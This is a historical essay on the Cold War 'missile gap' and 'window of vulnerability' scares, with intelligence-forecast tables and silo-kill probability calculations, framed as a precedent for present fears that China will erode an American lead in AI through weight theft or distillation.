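# The missile gap and the window of vulnerability as precedents for fears of a lost AI lead

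## The two missile scares and the terms needed to follow them

Twice during the Cold War, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had gained, or would soon gain, a decisive advantage in nuclear missiles. The first scare, the missile gap, lasted from 1957 to 1961. The second, the window of vulnerability, lasted from about 1976 to 1983. The United States pursued major weapons programmes during both, and each time the alarm faded within a few years. People now compare these episodes to the newer fear that the United States will lose its lead over China in artificial intelligence (AI).

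### Nuclear forces and deterrence

Both scares concerned the intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, a land-based missile able to carry a nuclear warhead between the United States and the Soviet Union. The flight takes about half an hour, while a bomber takes many hours, and in the 1950s neither country could stop a warhead in flight. Intermediate-range ballistic missiles (IRBMs) work the same way over shorter distances. The United States planned to station its own in Europe, within range of Soviet territory.

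From the 1960s the United States kept three kinds of long-range nuclear force: ICBMs, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Most of the ICBMs stood in silos, which are underground concrete shafts. A silo cannot move, so an enemy who knows its location can aim at it. Submarines are very hard to find at sea, but in the 1970s their missiles were less accurate than ICBMs. Bombers can take off on warning and turn back if the warning proves false, but they are easy targets on the ground and have to get past enemy defences in the air. In 1957 the United States had hardly any missiles hidden at sea or bombers ready to take off on warning. It relied on the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), most of them parked in the open at a limited number of bases.

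Counterforce is the use of nuclear weapons against an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb such an attack and still retaliate with devastating force. When both sides have this capability, neither can gain by attacking first, which strategists call mutual deterrence. Pentagon analysts described this condition to the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, in January 1961. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on that briefing, they doubted that counterforce alone would spare the United States unacceptable damage, even if it struck first. They expected that each country could keep a retaliatory force that the other could not neutralise "without a major technological breakthrough". Those who raised the alarm in both missile scares feared that the United States was about to lose its second-strike capability.

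### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an ICBM. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history by Bird and Bird published by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), recounts that American analysts believed the missile had flown from a new launch centre in Kazakhstan to the Kamchatka Peninsula, near the Pacific coast. On 4 October a rocket of the same type put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Sputnik made the greater impression on the public, since people could see it pass overhead at night. *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare*, a RealClearHistory article by former Senate intelligence staffer Greg Thielmann, points out that the August test had more immediate implications for American security. The United States had not yet matched either feat.

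A month after Sputnik, President Eisenhower received a secret report titled *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (Security Resources Panel, 1957). It is usually called the Gaither Report, after the panel's first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* traces the report to an April 1957 meeting of the National Security Council, which authorised several studies of fallout shelters and civil defence. More than ninety people worked on the report, including scientists, businessmen and retired officers, and they widened the question from how to shelter civilians to how to prevent an attack.

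The Security Resources Panel concluded that the safety of the population depended mainly on SAC, and that SAC was exposed. Soviet aircraft could already catch its bombers on the ground in a surprise attack at a time of low tension, when the bombers were not on alert. By 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to attack with ICBMs, against which the bombers would be "almost completely vulnerable under present programs". The panel thought the threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960. It also judged that the Soviet Union had "probably surpassed us in ICBM development", and that Soviet military spending might be double the American level within a decade if it kept growing as it had in the 1950s and American spending stayed flat.

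The panel sorted its proposals by value for money. The most valuable were those that protected or enlarged the retaliatory force:

- putting SAC on alert, so that perhaps 500 armed bombers could leave within the available warning time, and later within 7 to 22 minutes;
- building a radar system to detect incoming ICBMs, spreading the bombers over more airfields and giving many of them blast-resistant shelters;
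- raising the planned first force of IRBMs from 60 to 240 and of ICBMs from 80 to 600, with hardened bases for the ICBMs as soon as possible;
- speeding up Polaris, the first American submarine-launched ballistic missile.

These measures would cost an estimated $19 billion over five years, when the annual defence budget was $38 billion. A second group, which included a nationwide programme of fallout shelters and stronger air defences, would add $25 billion.

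Two other passages don't fit the report's reputation as a simple alarm. The panel admitted that "we have too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities, and it urged the government to gather better intelligence even at some risk. In its timetable, the panel also noted that the Soviet bomber force was as vulnerable to surprise attack as the American one. Once SAC had an effective alert, the panel wrote, the United States could make a decisive attack even after being surprised. The panel thought that might be the best time to negotiate, because the American position might never be so strong again.

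Eisenhower kept the report secret. Several members wanted it published "to alert the people", according to the *National Guardian* (1958), a left-wing weekly, but the president overruled them. It stayed secret for about six weeks, until the *Washington Post* printed an account of its contents on 20 December 1957. The *New York Herald Tribune* followed on 22 December. The full text remained classified until 1973, so for fifteen years the public knew the report mainly through leaks, which emphasized the danger.

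The phrase "missile gap" entered politics the following summer. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy (1958) argued that the country could afford the steps needed "to close the missile gap". He credited the word "gap" to General James Gavin and others. He expected the most dangerous years to be 1960 to 1964, when he said the Soviet Union would have several times as many missiles as the United States.

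Kennedy's argument did not depend on missile numbers alone. He set out what he called a deterrent ratio, made up of six factors. On one side he put Soviet striking power (a), the vulnerability of American retaliatory forces (c) and the strength of Soviet defences (e). On the other he put American defences (b), American retaliatory power (d) and the vulnerability of the Soviet Union itself (f). For a stalemate to hold,

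a + c + e ≤ b + d + f.

Kennedy conceded that the formula was somewhat oversimplified, and he gave no values for its six terms, so it can serve only as a checklist. It does show why more Soviet missiles seemed so dangerous. They raised (a) directly, and (c) was also high as long as the bombers were exposed. He thought that Soviet leaders, instead of attacking, would most likely use their superiority as a shield while they advanced through small wars, subversion and the blackmail of American allies, with no single step large enough to justify a nuclear war.

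Fred Kaplan, a journalist and historian of nuclear strategy, put the military point in similar terms at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. With enough missiles, the Soviet Union could disarm the United States in one surprise attack, or use that ability to extract concessions. Kaplan remembered the panel's year of greatest danger as 1961, later than the date in the report. Both the dates and the numbers in circulation varied considerably. Bird and Bird explain that Americans compared the ICBM force the United States had already planned with an estimate of the future Soviet force. The estimates came from the National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), in which the American intelligence agencies set out their agreed judgement and recorded dissents. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the highest guesses. In February 1959 he announced that his country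 had organised the mass production of ICBMs.

Democrats made the gap a theme of the 1960 election, which Kennedy won. The belief was discredited within a year, awkwardly for the new administration. In February 1961 McNamara told reporters at a background briefing that the Soviet Union probably had no more ICBMs than the United States. Newspapers ran headlines the next day that the gap was gone. According to Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*, the White House press secretary called the stories "absolutely wrong", and Kennedy declined to comment until a review of American forces was complete. A few weeks earlier, Eisenhower had said in his last message to Congress that the missile gap showed every sign of being a fiction, like the "bomber gap" that had worried Washington a few years before.

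McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, later told the broadcaster WGBH that by February or March 1961 the two men had concluded that the gap ran in America's favour. Official estimates took longer to change. As the new Corona reconnaissance satellites photographed more of the Soviet Union that year, the intelligence agencies sharply cut their figure for Soviet ICBMs between June and September. Gilpatric made the new view public in a speech on 21 October. In the speech, which Time's *Our Real Strength* excerpts, he said that American forces could do as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. He called this "a second-strike capability". Kennedy later joked, on a White House recording that the JFK Library has played in public, that he was one of the patriotic and misguided men who had spread the myth.

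### The window of vulnerability, about 1976 to 1983

By the early 1970s both countries had large missile forces, and each could count the other's silos by satellite. A 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and the second scare grew out of that omission.

The new device was the MIRV (multiple independently targeted re-entry vehicle), which let one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target. The United States introduced MIRVs in 1970, and the Soviet Union began to deploy them on a new generation of large ICBMs from 1974. MIRVs mattered because they could make striking first seem advantageous. Suppose that two countries have 1,000 ICBMs each, and that an attacker sends two warheads at every silo to allow for misses. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would need 2,000 missiles, twice as many as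 it has. With ten warheads per missile, it would need only 200 and would have 800 left in reserve. The advantage depends on the warheads being accurate enough to destroy a hardened silo. Engineers measure that accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the target within which half the warheads land.

From 1976, a group of American strategists and former officials argued that Soviet missiles were approaching this point. Paul Nitze, who had helped write the Gaither Report, was among the most prominent. He served on Team B, a panel of outside experts the CIA invited that year to challenge its own estimate of Soviet forces, and helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for a larger defence effort. In the scenario they feared, the Soviet Union destroys most American ICBMs with part of its force and holds the rest back. The president still has submarines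 and some bombers, but the submarine missiles are not accurate enough to hit Soviet silos. He can attack Soviet cities and lose American cities in return, or give way. As in Kennedy's speech, the Soviet Union might profit without firing if both governments knew how such an exchange would end.

The "window" was the period between when Soviet missiles became able to do this and when new American weapons would be ready. President Carter approved a new ICBM, the MX, in 1979, and planned to shuttle the missiles among a much larger number of shelters so that Soviet planners would not know where to aim. Ronald Reagan made the window an issue in the 1980 election. On 2 October 1981, as president, he declared that "a window of vulnerability is opening" and announced a programme of new strategic weapons, including the MX and the B-1 bomber (Reagan, 1981, *Remarks and a Question-and-Answer Session With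 Reporters*). He wrote in his diary that day that there would be 100 MX missiles and "no multiple shelter plan" (Reagan, 1981, *Diary Entry*). The first 36 would go into silos built for older missiles, even though the alarm had been about the vulnerability of fixed silos.

Congress resisted one basing plan after another, and in January 1983 Reagan turned to a bipartisan commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general and former national security adviser. In its April report, the Scowcroft Commission agreed that Soviet missiles threatened the silos but held that ICBMs, submarines and bombers had to be judged together. It recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos after all and developing a small single-warhead missile, which would be a less tempting target. Afterwards, people in Washington largely stopped talking about the window of vulnerability.

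### How the two fears differed

The missile gap was a fear about how many missiles the Soviet Union had or would soon have. Nobody in Washington could count Soviet ICBMs before the satellites, and the dispute ended once satellites made a count possible. In the window of vulnerability debate, both sides accepted roughly the same count but disagreed about what would happen if the Soviet Union fired those missiles at American silos: how accurately the warheads would land, how many would fail, how much blast a silo could withstand, and what an American president would do next. No country had ever attempted such an attack, so the answers had to come from test data, calculation and guesses about how leaders would behave, and better photographs could not have settled the dispute. The forces thought to be vulnerable had also changed, from bombers on open airfields to missiles in concrete silos.

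### The present fear about AI

Many American officials and AI companies today fear that China will erase an American lead in AI by copying American models. An AI lead is the distance between one country's best models and another's, usually stated in months. A country can be further ahead on one test than on another, so a figure in months means little without the measure it is based on.

A rival can copy an AI model in two main ways. The first is to obtain the model weights, the very large set of numbers that make up a trained model, which the developer arrives at through long and expensive computation. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating that computation. Some developers publish their weights, but the leading American companies keep those of their best models secret, so a rival would need a break-in or an insider's help. The second way is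 distillation, which doesn't require access to the weights. The rival puts many questions to the model, often through the same paid service that ordinary customers use, and trains its own model on the answers. The new model picks up some of the original's abilities.

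## Intelligence forecasts compared with what the Soviet Union deployed

Between 1957 and 1961, American intelligence agencies issued secret National Intelligence Estimates of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had and how many it would soon have. Politicians and journalists learned the figures piecemeal, through leaks and testimony. Later in the 1960s, analysts reviewed the whole Soviet programme and worked out how many launchers had been ready at each date, so historians can compare the forecasts with those counts.

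| Estimate | Forecast | Launchers counted later |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 operational ICBMs possible between mid-1960 and mid-1961 | 4 at both dates |
| February 1960 | 35 launchers in mid-1960 | 4 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961 | 4 |
| February 1960 | 350 to 450 launchers in mid-1963 | 91 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in mid-1961 | 4 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers already operational | 4 to 6, depending on what counts |
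| September 1961 | 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963 | 91 |

Most of the later counts come from an internal CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird reprint. In 1957 the agencies forecast the number of missiles, but from February 1960 they gave more weight to the number of launchers, since a missile is useless without a pad, fuelling equipment and a crew. One launcher can also fire a second missile some hours after the first.

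The December 1957 figure described what the Soviet Union could achieve. In a 1968 talking paper, Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer who had worked on the estimates, called it the greatest overestimate of the period. The paper is in the file released as CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). In November 1957, about five weeks after Sputnik, the agencies had expected the Soviet Union to have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 if it made a crash effort. In December they moved the forecast date earlier. They also expected the first ten or so prototypes to become operational between mid-1958 and mid-1959 (CIA, 1957).

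The February 1960 estimate is harder to excuse because it described the programme the agencies believed was under way. They expected that programme to put 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, according to the conclusions in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. The forecast looked only sixteen months ahead and was too high by a factor of 35 to 50. Even the Army and Navy, the most sceptical members of the intelligence board, expected about 140. Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, says the two services gave a figure of 50 in this estimate, but they did so only in the next one, in August 1960.

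### Ellsberg's four missiles

Many accounts of September 1961 give a lower figure than 10 to 25 Soviet ICBMs. Daniel Ellsberg was then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an Air Force research contractor. He told The Real News Network that he saw a new estimate in the Pentagon, without the necessary clearance, and learned that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs. The American Prospect (1994) attributes the same number to a 1961 National Intelligence Estimate and places all four missiles at Plesetsk, in northern Russia.

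In *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had "10-25 launchers from which missiles can be fired against the US". The low end allowed for the possibility that the Soviet Union could fire only "a token ICBM salvo from a few launchers", at the Tyuratam test range in Kazakhstan and perhaps at Plesetsk. The high end allowed for complexes that the analysts had not found. The text published by the Office of the Historian, which omits some lines that are still classified, does not give a count of four.

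Four is nonetheless close to the actual number. The first Soviet ICBM was the R-7, which NATO called the SS-6. According to RussianSpaceWeb, a history of the Soviet space programme, its first pad at Plesetsk became operational in December 1959 and two more entered service on 15 July 1961. The site's page on the pads dates the remaining Plesetsk pad to 15 April 1960 and adds two at Tyuratam, for a total of six. NTI's *Plesetsk Cosmodrome* also lists four launch sites at Plesetsk, and FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, counts six in all. It is less clear whether both Tyuratam pads could have fired armed missiles. In their October 1963 estimate, published by the Office of the Historian as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), American analysts concluded that deployment of the R-7 "was limited to four launchers at one complex".

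Ellsberg's number fits the launchers at Plesetsk, but the number in the NIE of September 1961 was different. He may have heard a count of the launchers identified so far and taken it for the estimate. His memory of the other figures was also inexact. He recalled a CIA estimate of about 120 and a State Department estimate of about 160 for 1961, but in June the agencies had estimated 50 to 100, with a State Department dissent of 75 to 125. He also remembered that satellites had by then covered every possible site, but the agencies thought work was probably under way at complexes they had not discovered.

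The pad dates also cast slight doubt on the table's figure of four for mid-1960 and mid-1961. Only two of the Plesetsk pads were ready on those dates, so the figure is correct only if it includes the two at Tyuratam. The forecasts were so far off that this hardly changes the size of their error.

### How the analysts reached such high numbers

American radars and listening posts could track Soviet missile tests. Analysts used the signals to work out a missile's size, range and probable accuracy. But they could not see where the Soviet Union was building missiles or putting them into service.

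Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the NIEs, explained the difference in a note he dictated on 14 February 1961 for the CIA director to use before Congress. The note is in the same CIA file as Stoertz's paper. Kent was confident that the agencies had detected virtually every successful Soviet ICBM launch. He wrote that the evidence on production and deployment was so "fragmentary and equivocal" that the analysts would have preferred to make no numerical estimate. But because the ICBM was the one threat to which the United States had no answer, he wrote, "we do not have the option whether or not to talk in numbers". Stoertz gave the same reason seven years later, saying that defence planners needed figures.

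Because the evidence was incomplete, the analysts relied on inference. For the February 1960 estimate, they calculated how many missiles Soviet planners would need to cripple the bases of the Strategic Air Command. They found that 400 to 500 on launchers in mid-1961 would give the planners a very high assurance of doing severe damage. The analysts saw no sign of the crash programme needed to build such a force, so they chose a lower range of 140 to 200. Parkinson and Potter explain that the low end matched the output of one factory and the high end that of two. The analysts warned that their calculation was sensitive to its assumptions, but a reader who saw only the range could easily have taken it for something closer to a count.

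Kaplan traces the number 500 to an earlier scare about Soviet bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés reported 28 of the new Bison bombers. Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed, and the 1956 NIE predicted 500 bombers able to reach the United States within four or five years. The forecast depended on the belief that the factory built Bisons in batches of ten. CIA economists experienced in reading Soviet serial numbers studied photographs of the planes and found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was building Bisons in batches of five, so production was about half what the Air Force thought.

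After Sputnik, the agencies dropped their forecast of 500 Soviet bombers and, in Kaplan's account, simply forecast 500 ICBMs instead. He may be oversimplifying. American targeting studies had suggested that an attacker would need roughly 500 bombers, and the February 1960 calculation for missiles gave a similar number. In both cases the analysts started from the number of American targets. A Soviet government that did not intend to attack all of them would have needed far fewer weapons, however many it could produce.

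### Evidence that failed to appear

Signs that the forecasts of Soviet ICBMs were wrong accumulated from 1958. In August of that year Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, the company that made the American Atlas ICBM, went to the CIA with Senator Stuart Symington. Lanphier claimed that the agency was hiding most of the Soviet ICBM tests from its director, Allen Dulles. The CIA had detected six. An investigation found no others, and one likely explanation was that Lanphier's sources had also counted tests of shorter-range missiles. Lanphier objected that six could not be right, because in Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready, and the intelligence agencies were forecasting 100 operational Soviet ICBMs within a year or two. His reasoning was sound, but the CIA's count was correct, so the forecast was too high.

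In November 1958, a panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by the following July. By August 1959 there had been 15. The panel no longer believed that the Soviet Union was running a crash programme, but still thought it could have 400 to 500 missiles operational by late 1962. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA branch that studied Soviet missile production, estimated from the American programme that a force of the size projected in the National Intelligence Estimates would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had found any sign of them.

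In early 1960 the intelligence agencies pooled their evidence on Soviet launch sites. Air Force intelligence had not previously shared the evidence behind its long list of suspected sites. A joint working group obtained the list and reviewed about 95 locations. By April it had confirmed one site, the Tyuratam test range, and found no probable ones. It classed four others, including Plesetsk, as possible and most of the rest as doubtful or negative. One of the analysts involved later wrote in *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a National Security Agency article, that Tyuratam was the only operational site they found and that the group's chairman told Dulles so in person, although the finding contradicted the current NIE.

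The group was much more accurate than the NIE, but it missed Plesetsk, where one pad had been operational since December and a second was about to become operational. Analysts who refused to treat missing evidence as proof of absence therefore had some justification, but they wrongly supposed that the undiscovered force was large. According to Stoertz, they followed the rule that a lack of firm evidence of deployment "could not be interpreted to mean absence of deployment". In the August 1960 estimate, which the Office of the Historian published as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence consisted of negative indications, and that rejecting it "leads to unrealistic over-estimation".

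His colleagues could not agree on a forecast, so they printed three possible Soviet programmes, which would produce 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy backed the lowest, Dulles the middle one and the Air Force the highest. The true figure for mid-1963 was 91 launchers. U-2 spy flights might have narrowed the range that spring, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down Gary Powers's plane on its way to Plesetsk, and the flights over Soviet territory ended.

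### What changed in 1961

In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite returned more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. But the pictures were coarse. Even in June 1961, six months after a mission photographed Plesetsk, the agencies could not tell whether the Soviet missile force was small or whether they had failed to detect a large one. In an annex on method, CIA (1961) analysts conceded that they relied much more on indirect evidence for their missile figures than for their bomber figures, and that the trends were "at best only dimly seen".

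Two other sources helped analysts interpret the photographs. In October 1960 a rocket exploded at Tyuratam and killed Marshal Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces. Analysts slowly established that it was a new type of ICBM. Until then they had thought the continuing R-7 tests meant that Moscow would deploy the R-7 widely. With a successor so far along, Moscow might well deploy only a few R-7s and wait for the new missile. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the CIA and the British, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force barely existed. He added that the force would eventually be large because the whole Soviet economy was supporting it.

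In May, according to CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the agency cut its estimate for mid-1961 from 150 to between 50 and 100, and noted that a strict reading of the evidence could put it below 50. Photographs from June and July then clearly showed two ICBM complexes whose layout resembled that of the launchers at the test range. Analysts now knew what a Soviet missile base looked like from above, so they could treat a picture without one as evidence against a suspected site. They removed many sites from their list, but also found complexes at Kostroma and Yoshkar-Ola, which nobody had suspected. On 6 September the CIA's acting director, Cabell, advised in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor* that 50 to 100 was probably too high. About two weeks later the agencies adopted an estimate of 10 to 25, which Stoertz still judged "somewhat high".

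Only the Air Force still disagreed. Its intelligence chief maintained that the Soviet Union had about 50 operational launchers in mid-1961 and would have 250 by mid-1963. He argued that a missile available so early, with such a good test record, must have gone into service in substantial numbers.

### Uncertainty, interest and bias

Stoertz's paper in effect attributes the errors to honest uncertainty. It is true that the agencies had little evidence and no long American experience with missiles to compare it with, that they consulted dozens of outside experts, and that they printed their dissents. But uncertainty alone should produce some guesses that are too low, and every American figure for mid-1961 in the February 1960 estimate was far too high. Uncertainty also doesn't easily explain why British intelligence estimated the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately from very similar, perhaps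 identical, raw material. British analysts had started from different assumptions about what Moscow was likely to do. They were no better in general, and for most of the period they did poorly on the shorter-range missiles.

American intelligence agencies underestimated Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States, in the same years that they overestimated Soviet ICBMs. In September 1961 they expected the shorter-range force to level off at 350 to 450 launchers in 1962 or 1963. By October 1963 they had identified about 675 launch positions, and admitted that they had difficulty understanding why Moscow wanted so many. If they assumed that Soviet planners cared most about striking the United States, they would overestimate the missiles aimed at America and underestimate those aimed at its allies. A general habit of exaggeration would not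 explain the underestimate.

Service interest explains the order of the estimates well. The Air Force, which wanted money for bombers and ICBMs, was always at or near the top, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, were at the bottom. Ellsberg remembered Air Force colleagues calling the low figures treasonous. But service interest doesn't explain the CIA's figures, which were nearly as bad even though the CIA had no missiles to buy. The Army and Navy's accuracy did not come from better evidence. Kaplan writes that the head of naval intelligence had for years refused to believe that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. The low missile estimates were right, but a man so reluctant to credit Soviet technology was likely to estimate low whatever the evidence.

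In 2009 the political scientist Jonathan Renshon put more weight on psychological bias. Some of what Stoertz recorded fits this explanation. Stoertz wrote that over the two years after the 1957 estimate, the analysts meant to make "relatively gradual adjustments", and they did. When the missiles failed to appear, they mostly postponed the date at which the Soviet Union would have 500 and kept the number the same. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which a first figure influences later ones even when little supports it. But caution could also explain this behaviour, since wrongly announcing that the threat had vanished would have done more harm than being slow to lower a number. The estimates don't show which was at work. The British comparison and the error over Europe suggest that beliefs about Soviet aims caused most of the error, and that the interests of the armed services mainly widened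 the range of estimates.

### The record after 1961

According to CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, American analysts underestimated Soviet ICBM launchers in the 1960s by about as many as they had overestimated them in the 1950s. The Soviet force was much larger by then, so the later error was a far smaller share of it. In October 1963 the agencies predicted 400 to 700 launchers by mid-1969 and saw no sign that Moscow was trying to match the United States in numbers. CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972) gives a count of 1,527. That count comes three years after mid-1969, so the comparison overstates the error, but the forecast was clearly too low.

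In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist who had warned in 1959 that American bombers were dangerously exposed, compared the forecasts that defence secretaries had given Congress during the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later built. He found that most of the forecasts had been too low. He used this finding to argue against the popular view that American exaggeration drove the arms race, and it encouraged the critics who obtained the Team B exercise in 1976. Wohlstetter had a position to defend, but the CIA's own history supports his finding on ICBMs.

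The forecasts then went from too low back to too high. In 1989 the CIA reviewed its forecasts of Soviet intercontinental forces and concluded that those made between 1974 and 1986 had overestimated how fast Moscow would modernise these forces. Newer missiles carried more warheads, so overestimating how fast they would be deployed also tended to make the warhead forecasts too high.

Forecasters may have relied too heavily each time on the most recent surprise. Sputnik led them to expect a rush of missiles. By 1963 they had seen the Soviet Union build far fewer than it could, and the programme had stalled for part of 1962. They therefore forecast a moderate pace, just before a very large expansion. After that expansion, they expected the rapid growth to continue. Three episodes are too few to establish a pattern, but the 1963 forecast shows that such forecasts don't always exaggerate.

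The accuracy of the forecasts depended more on how far ahead the analysts were looking and what they could see. In September 1961 they forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the count was 91. By the time of the forecast they could photograph launch sites under construction, and each site took more than eighteen months to complete, so much of the 1963 force was already visible. They declined to give a number for dates beyond mid-1963 because they had not yet been able to use the new evidence to review the technical and political developments that would shape the programme after that.

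## Calculations of whether a Soviet strike could destroy American missile silos

The number that caused the most alarm in the window of vulnerability debate was the calculated share of the 1,000 silos housing Minuteman, the main American ICBM, that a Soviet attack would destroy. In 1981 the political scientist Warner Schilling wrote that the Soviet Union would soon be able, in theory, to destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs with as few as 210 of its own 1,400. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) quotes this as a common assumption of the time. If each of the 210 missiles carried ten warheads, the attack would use 2,100 warheads, or about two for every American silo.

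### How the calculation works

Four quantities describe the attack on a single silo:

- Yield is the energy a warhead releases, measured here in megatons. One megaton equals a million tons of TNT.
- Hardness is the blast pressure a silo can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi) above normal air pressure.
- Lethal radius is the distance from the explosion at which the pressure drops to the silo's hardness. A warhead that lands closer than this destroys the silo.
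- CEP is the radius within which half the warheads land.

If the misses scatter around the target in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one warhead lands within the lethal radius is

p = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²).

By the definition of CEP, p is 50 percent when the lethal radius equals the CEP. It rises to 94 percent when the lethal radius is twice the CEP. Accuracy matters much more than explosive power because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield, so halving the CEP raises p as much as multiplying the yield by eight.

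Some missiles fail to launch and some warheads fail to explode. If r is the share that work, a single warhead destroys the silo with probability rp. An attacker who sends two warheads fails only if both fail, so the chance of destroying the silo is

1 − (1 − rp)².

Suppose a half-megaton warhead is aimed at a silo hardened to about 2,000 psi, which gives a lethal radius of roughly 300 metres, and 80 percent of warheads work. These round numbers are illustrative; Podvig, for instance, assumes 1,500 psi for the Minuteman silos.

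| | CEP of 250 metres | CEP of 370 metres |
|---|---|---|
| (Lethal radius / CEP)² | 1.44 | 0.66 |
| Chance that a working warhead destroys the silo (p) | 63% | 37% |
| The same, allowing for failures (rp) | 51% | 29% |
| Chance that two warheads destroy the silo | 76% | 50% |

If Soviet missiles were 120 metres less accurate after a flight of more than 8,000 kilometres, the number of surviving American silos would rise from about 245 to 500 out of 1,000.

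The result applies to the whole force only if the attacker has enough accurate warheads to send two at every silo, or 2,000 for Minuteman alone. By 1979 the Soviet Union had more than 3,000 warheads on its MIRVed ICBMs. But its more accurate missiles began to enter service only that year, so an attack on every silo would at first have relied partly on older ones. The two warheads also have to come from different missiles. If both were on the same missile, one engine failure would keep both from reaching the silo, and the damage calculated with the formula would be too high.

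### How the accuracy estimates changed

Analysts had to infer the accuracy of Soviet missiles by tracking their test flights. When the first Soviet MIRVed missiles entered service in 1974, the American agencies agreed that their CEP was no better than about 470 metres. They expected the next generation, due in the early 1980s, to reach 280 metres. On those figures, the Soviet Union probably could not seriously threaten the silos until the mid-to-late 1980s.

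Two changes brought the danger forward. After a Team B panel challenged the agencies in 1976, they generally assumed a CEP of about 400 metres for the missiles already deployed. In October 1977, the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of its three MIRVed ICBMs, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19. The agencies estimated their CEP at 220 to 280 metres. Podvig thinks that analysts mistook the improved missiles for the new generation they had expected some years later. If so, the estimate came partly from an earlier forecast rather than from the tests. The analysts were right that better accuracy was a main goal of the Soviet programme, but overestimated how much Soviet engineers had achieved.

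With Podvig's figure of 1,500 psi for silo hardness, a half-megaton warhead has a lethal radius of about 330 metres. The table below uses the formula to show how much each change in accuracy mattered. It keeps these values and Podvig's 85 percent reliability constant, so the percentages are illustrative and not the agencies' own.

| American estimate | CEP | Silos destroyed by two warheads each |
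|---|---|---|
| First MIRVed missiles, as estimated in 1974 | 470 metres | 43% |
| The same missiles, as estimated after 1976 | 400 metres | 54% |
| Improved missiles, low estimate of accuracy | 280 metres | 78% |
| Improved missiles, high estimate of accuracy | 220 metres | 89% |

The last two results are close to the official ones. In 1981 the agencies judged that "in a well-executed strike", with two warheads per silo, Soviet ICBMs could destroy about 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman silos, and they expected this to rise to about 90 percent by the mid-1980s. When Podvig used the agencies' figures for accuracy and yield, his model also matched their results. Citing a 1976 article by John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin, he adds that simple models, if anything, tend to understate what an attacker could do. The formula was therefore not the source of the exaggeration. Most of the dispute was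 over whether Soviet warheads would typically miss by 250 metres or by 400.

According to the historian John Prados, the agencies revised their estimate of the SS-19's CEP in 1985, from about 220 metres to about 390. With the other values in the table unchanged, that would cut the share of silos destroyed from 89 to 55 percent. Soviet test records that became available decades later support the larger figure.

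In 1978 the agencies projected that by 1988 no more than about 17 of the 1,000 Minuteman silos would survive an attack with two warheads on each. The forecast of 90 percent in 1981 left about 100 silos, six times as many. For only 17 to survive, each warhead would need at least an 87 percent chance of both working and destroying its target. At the 85 percent reliability Podvig assumes, even warheads that never missed would leave 22 or 23 silos, so the agencies must have assumed more reliable missiles or some way for the attacker to replace those that failed.

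The same 1978 estimate projected that about 670 of 1,250 Soviet silo-based missiles would survive an American first strike in 1988, compared with 17 American missiles after a Soviet first strike. This suggested a huge Soviet advantage in what analysts called residual potential, the forces each side would have left after a first strike. Several American experts doubted that the comparison meant much, and the agencies dropped it in 1981.

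People arguing in public tended to drop the qualification "well-executed." In 1981 Richard Perle, then an assistant secretary of defense, wrote about SALT II, an arms treaty the two countries had signed in 1979. He argued that while the treaty was in force, the Soviet Union would have gained "the capacity to strike a knock-out blow" against American land-based missiles (quoted in Hafemeister, 1997, *Reflections on the GAO Report on the Nuclear Triad*).

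### Team B

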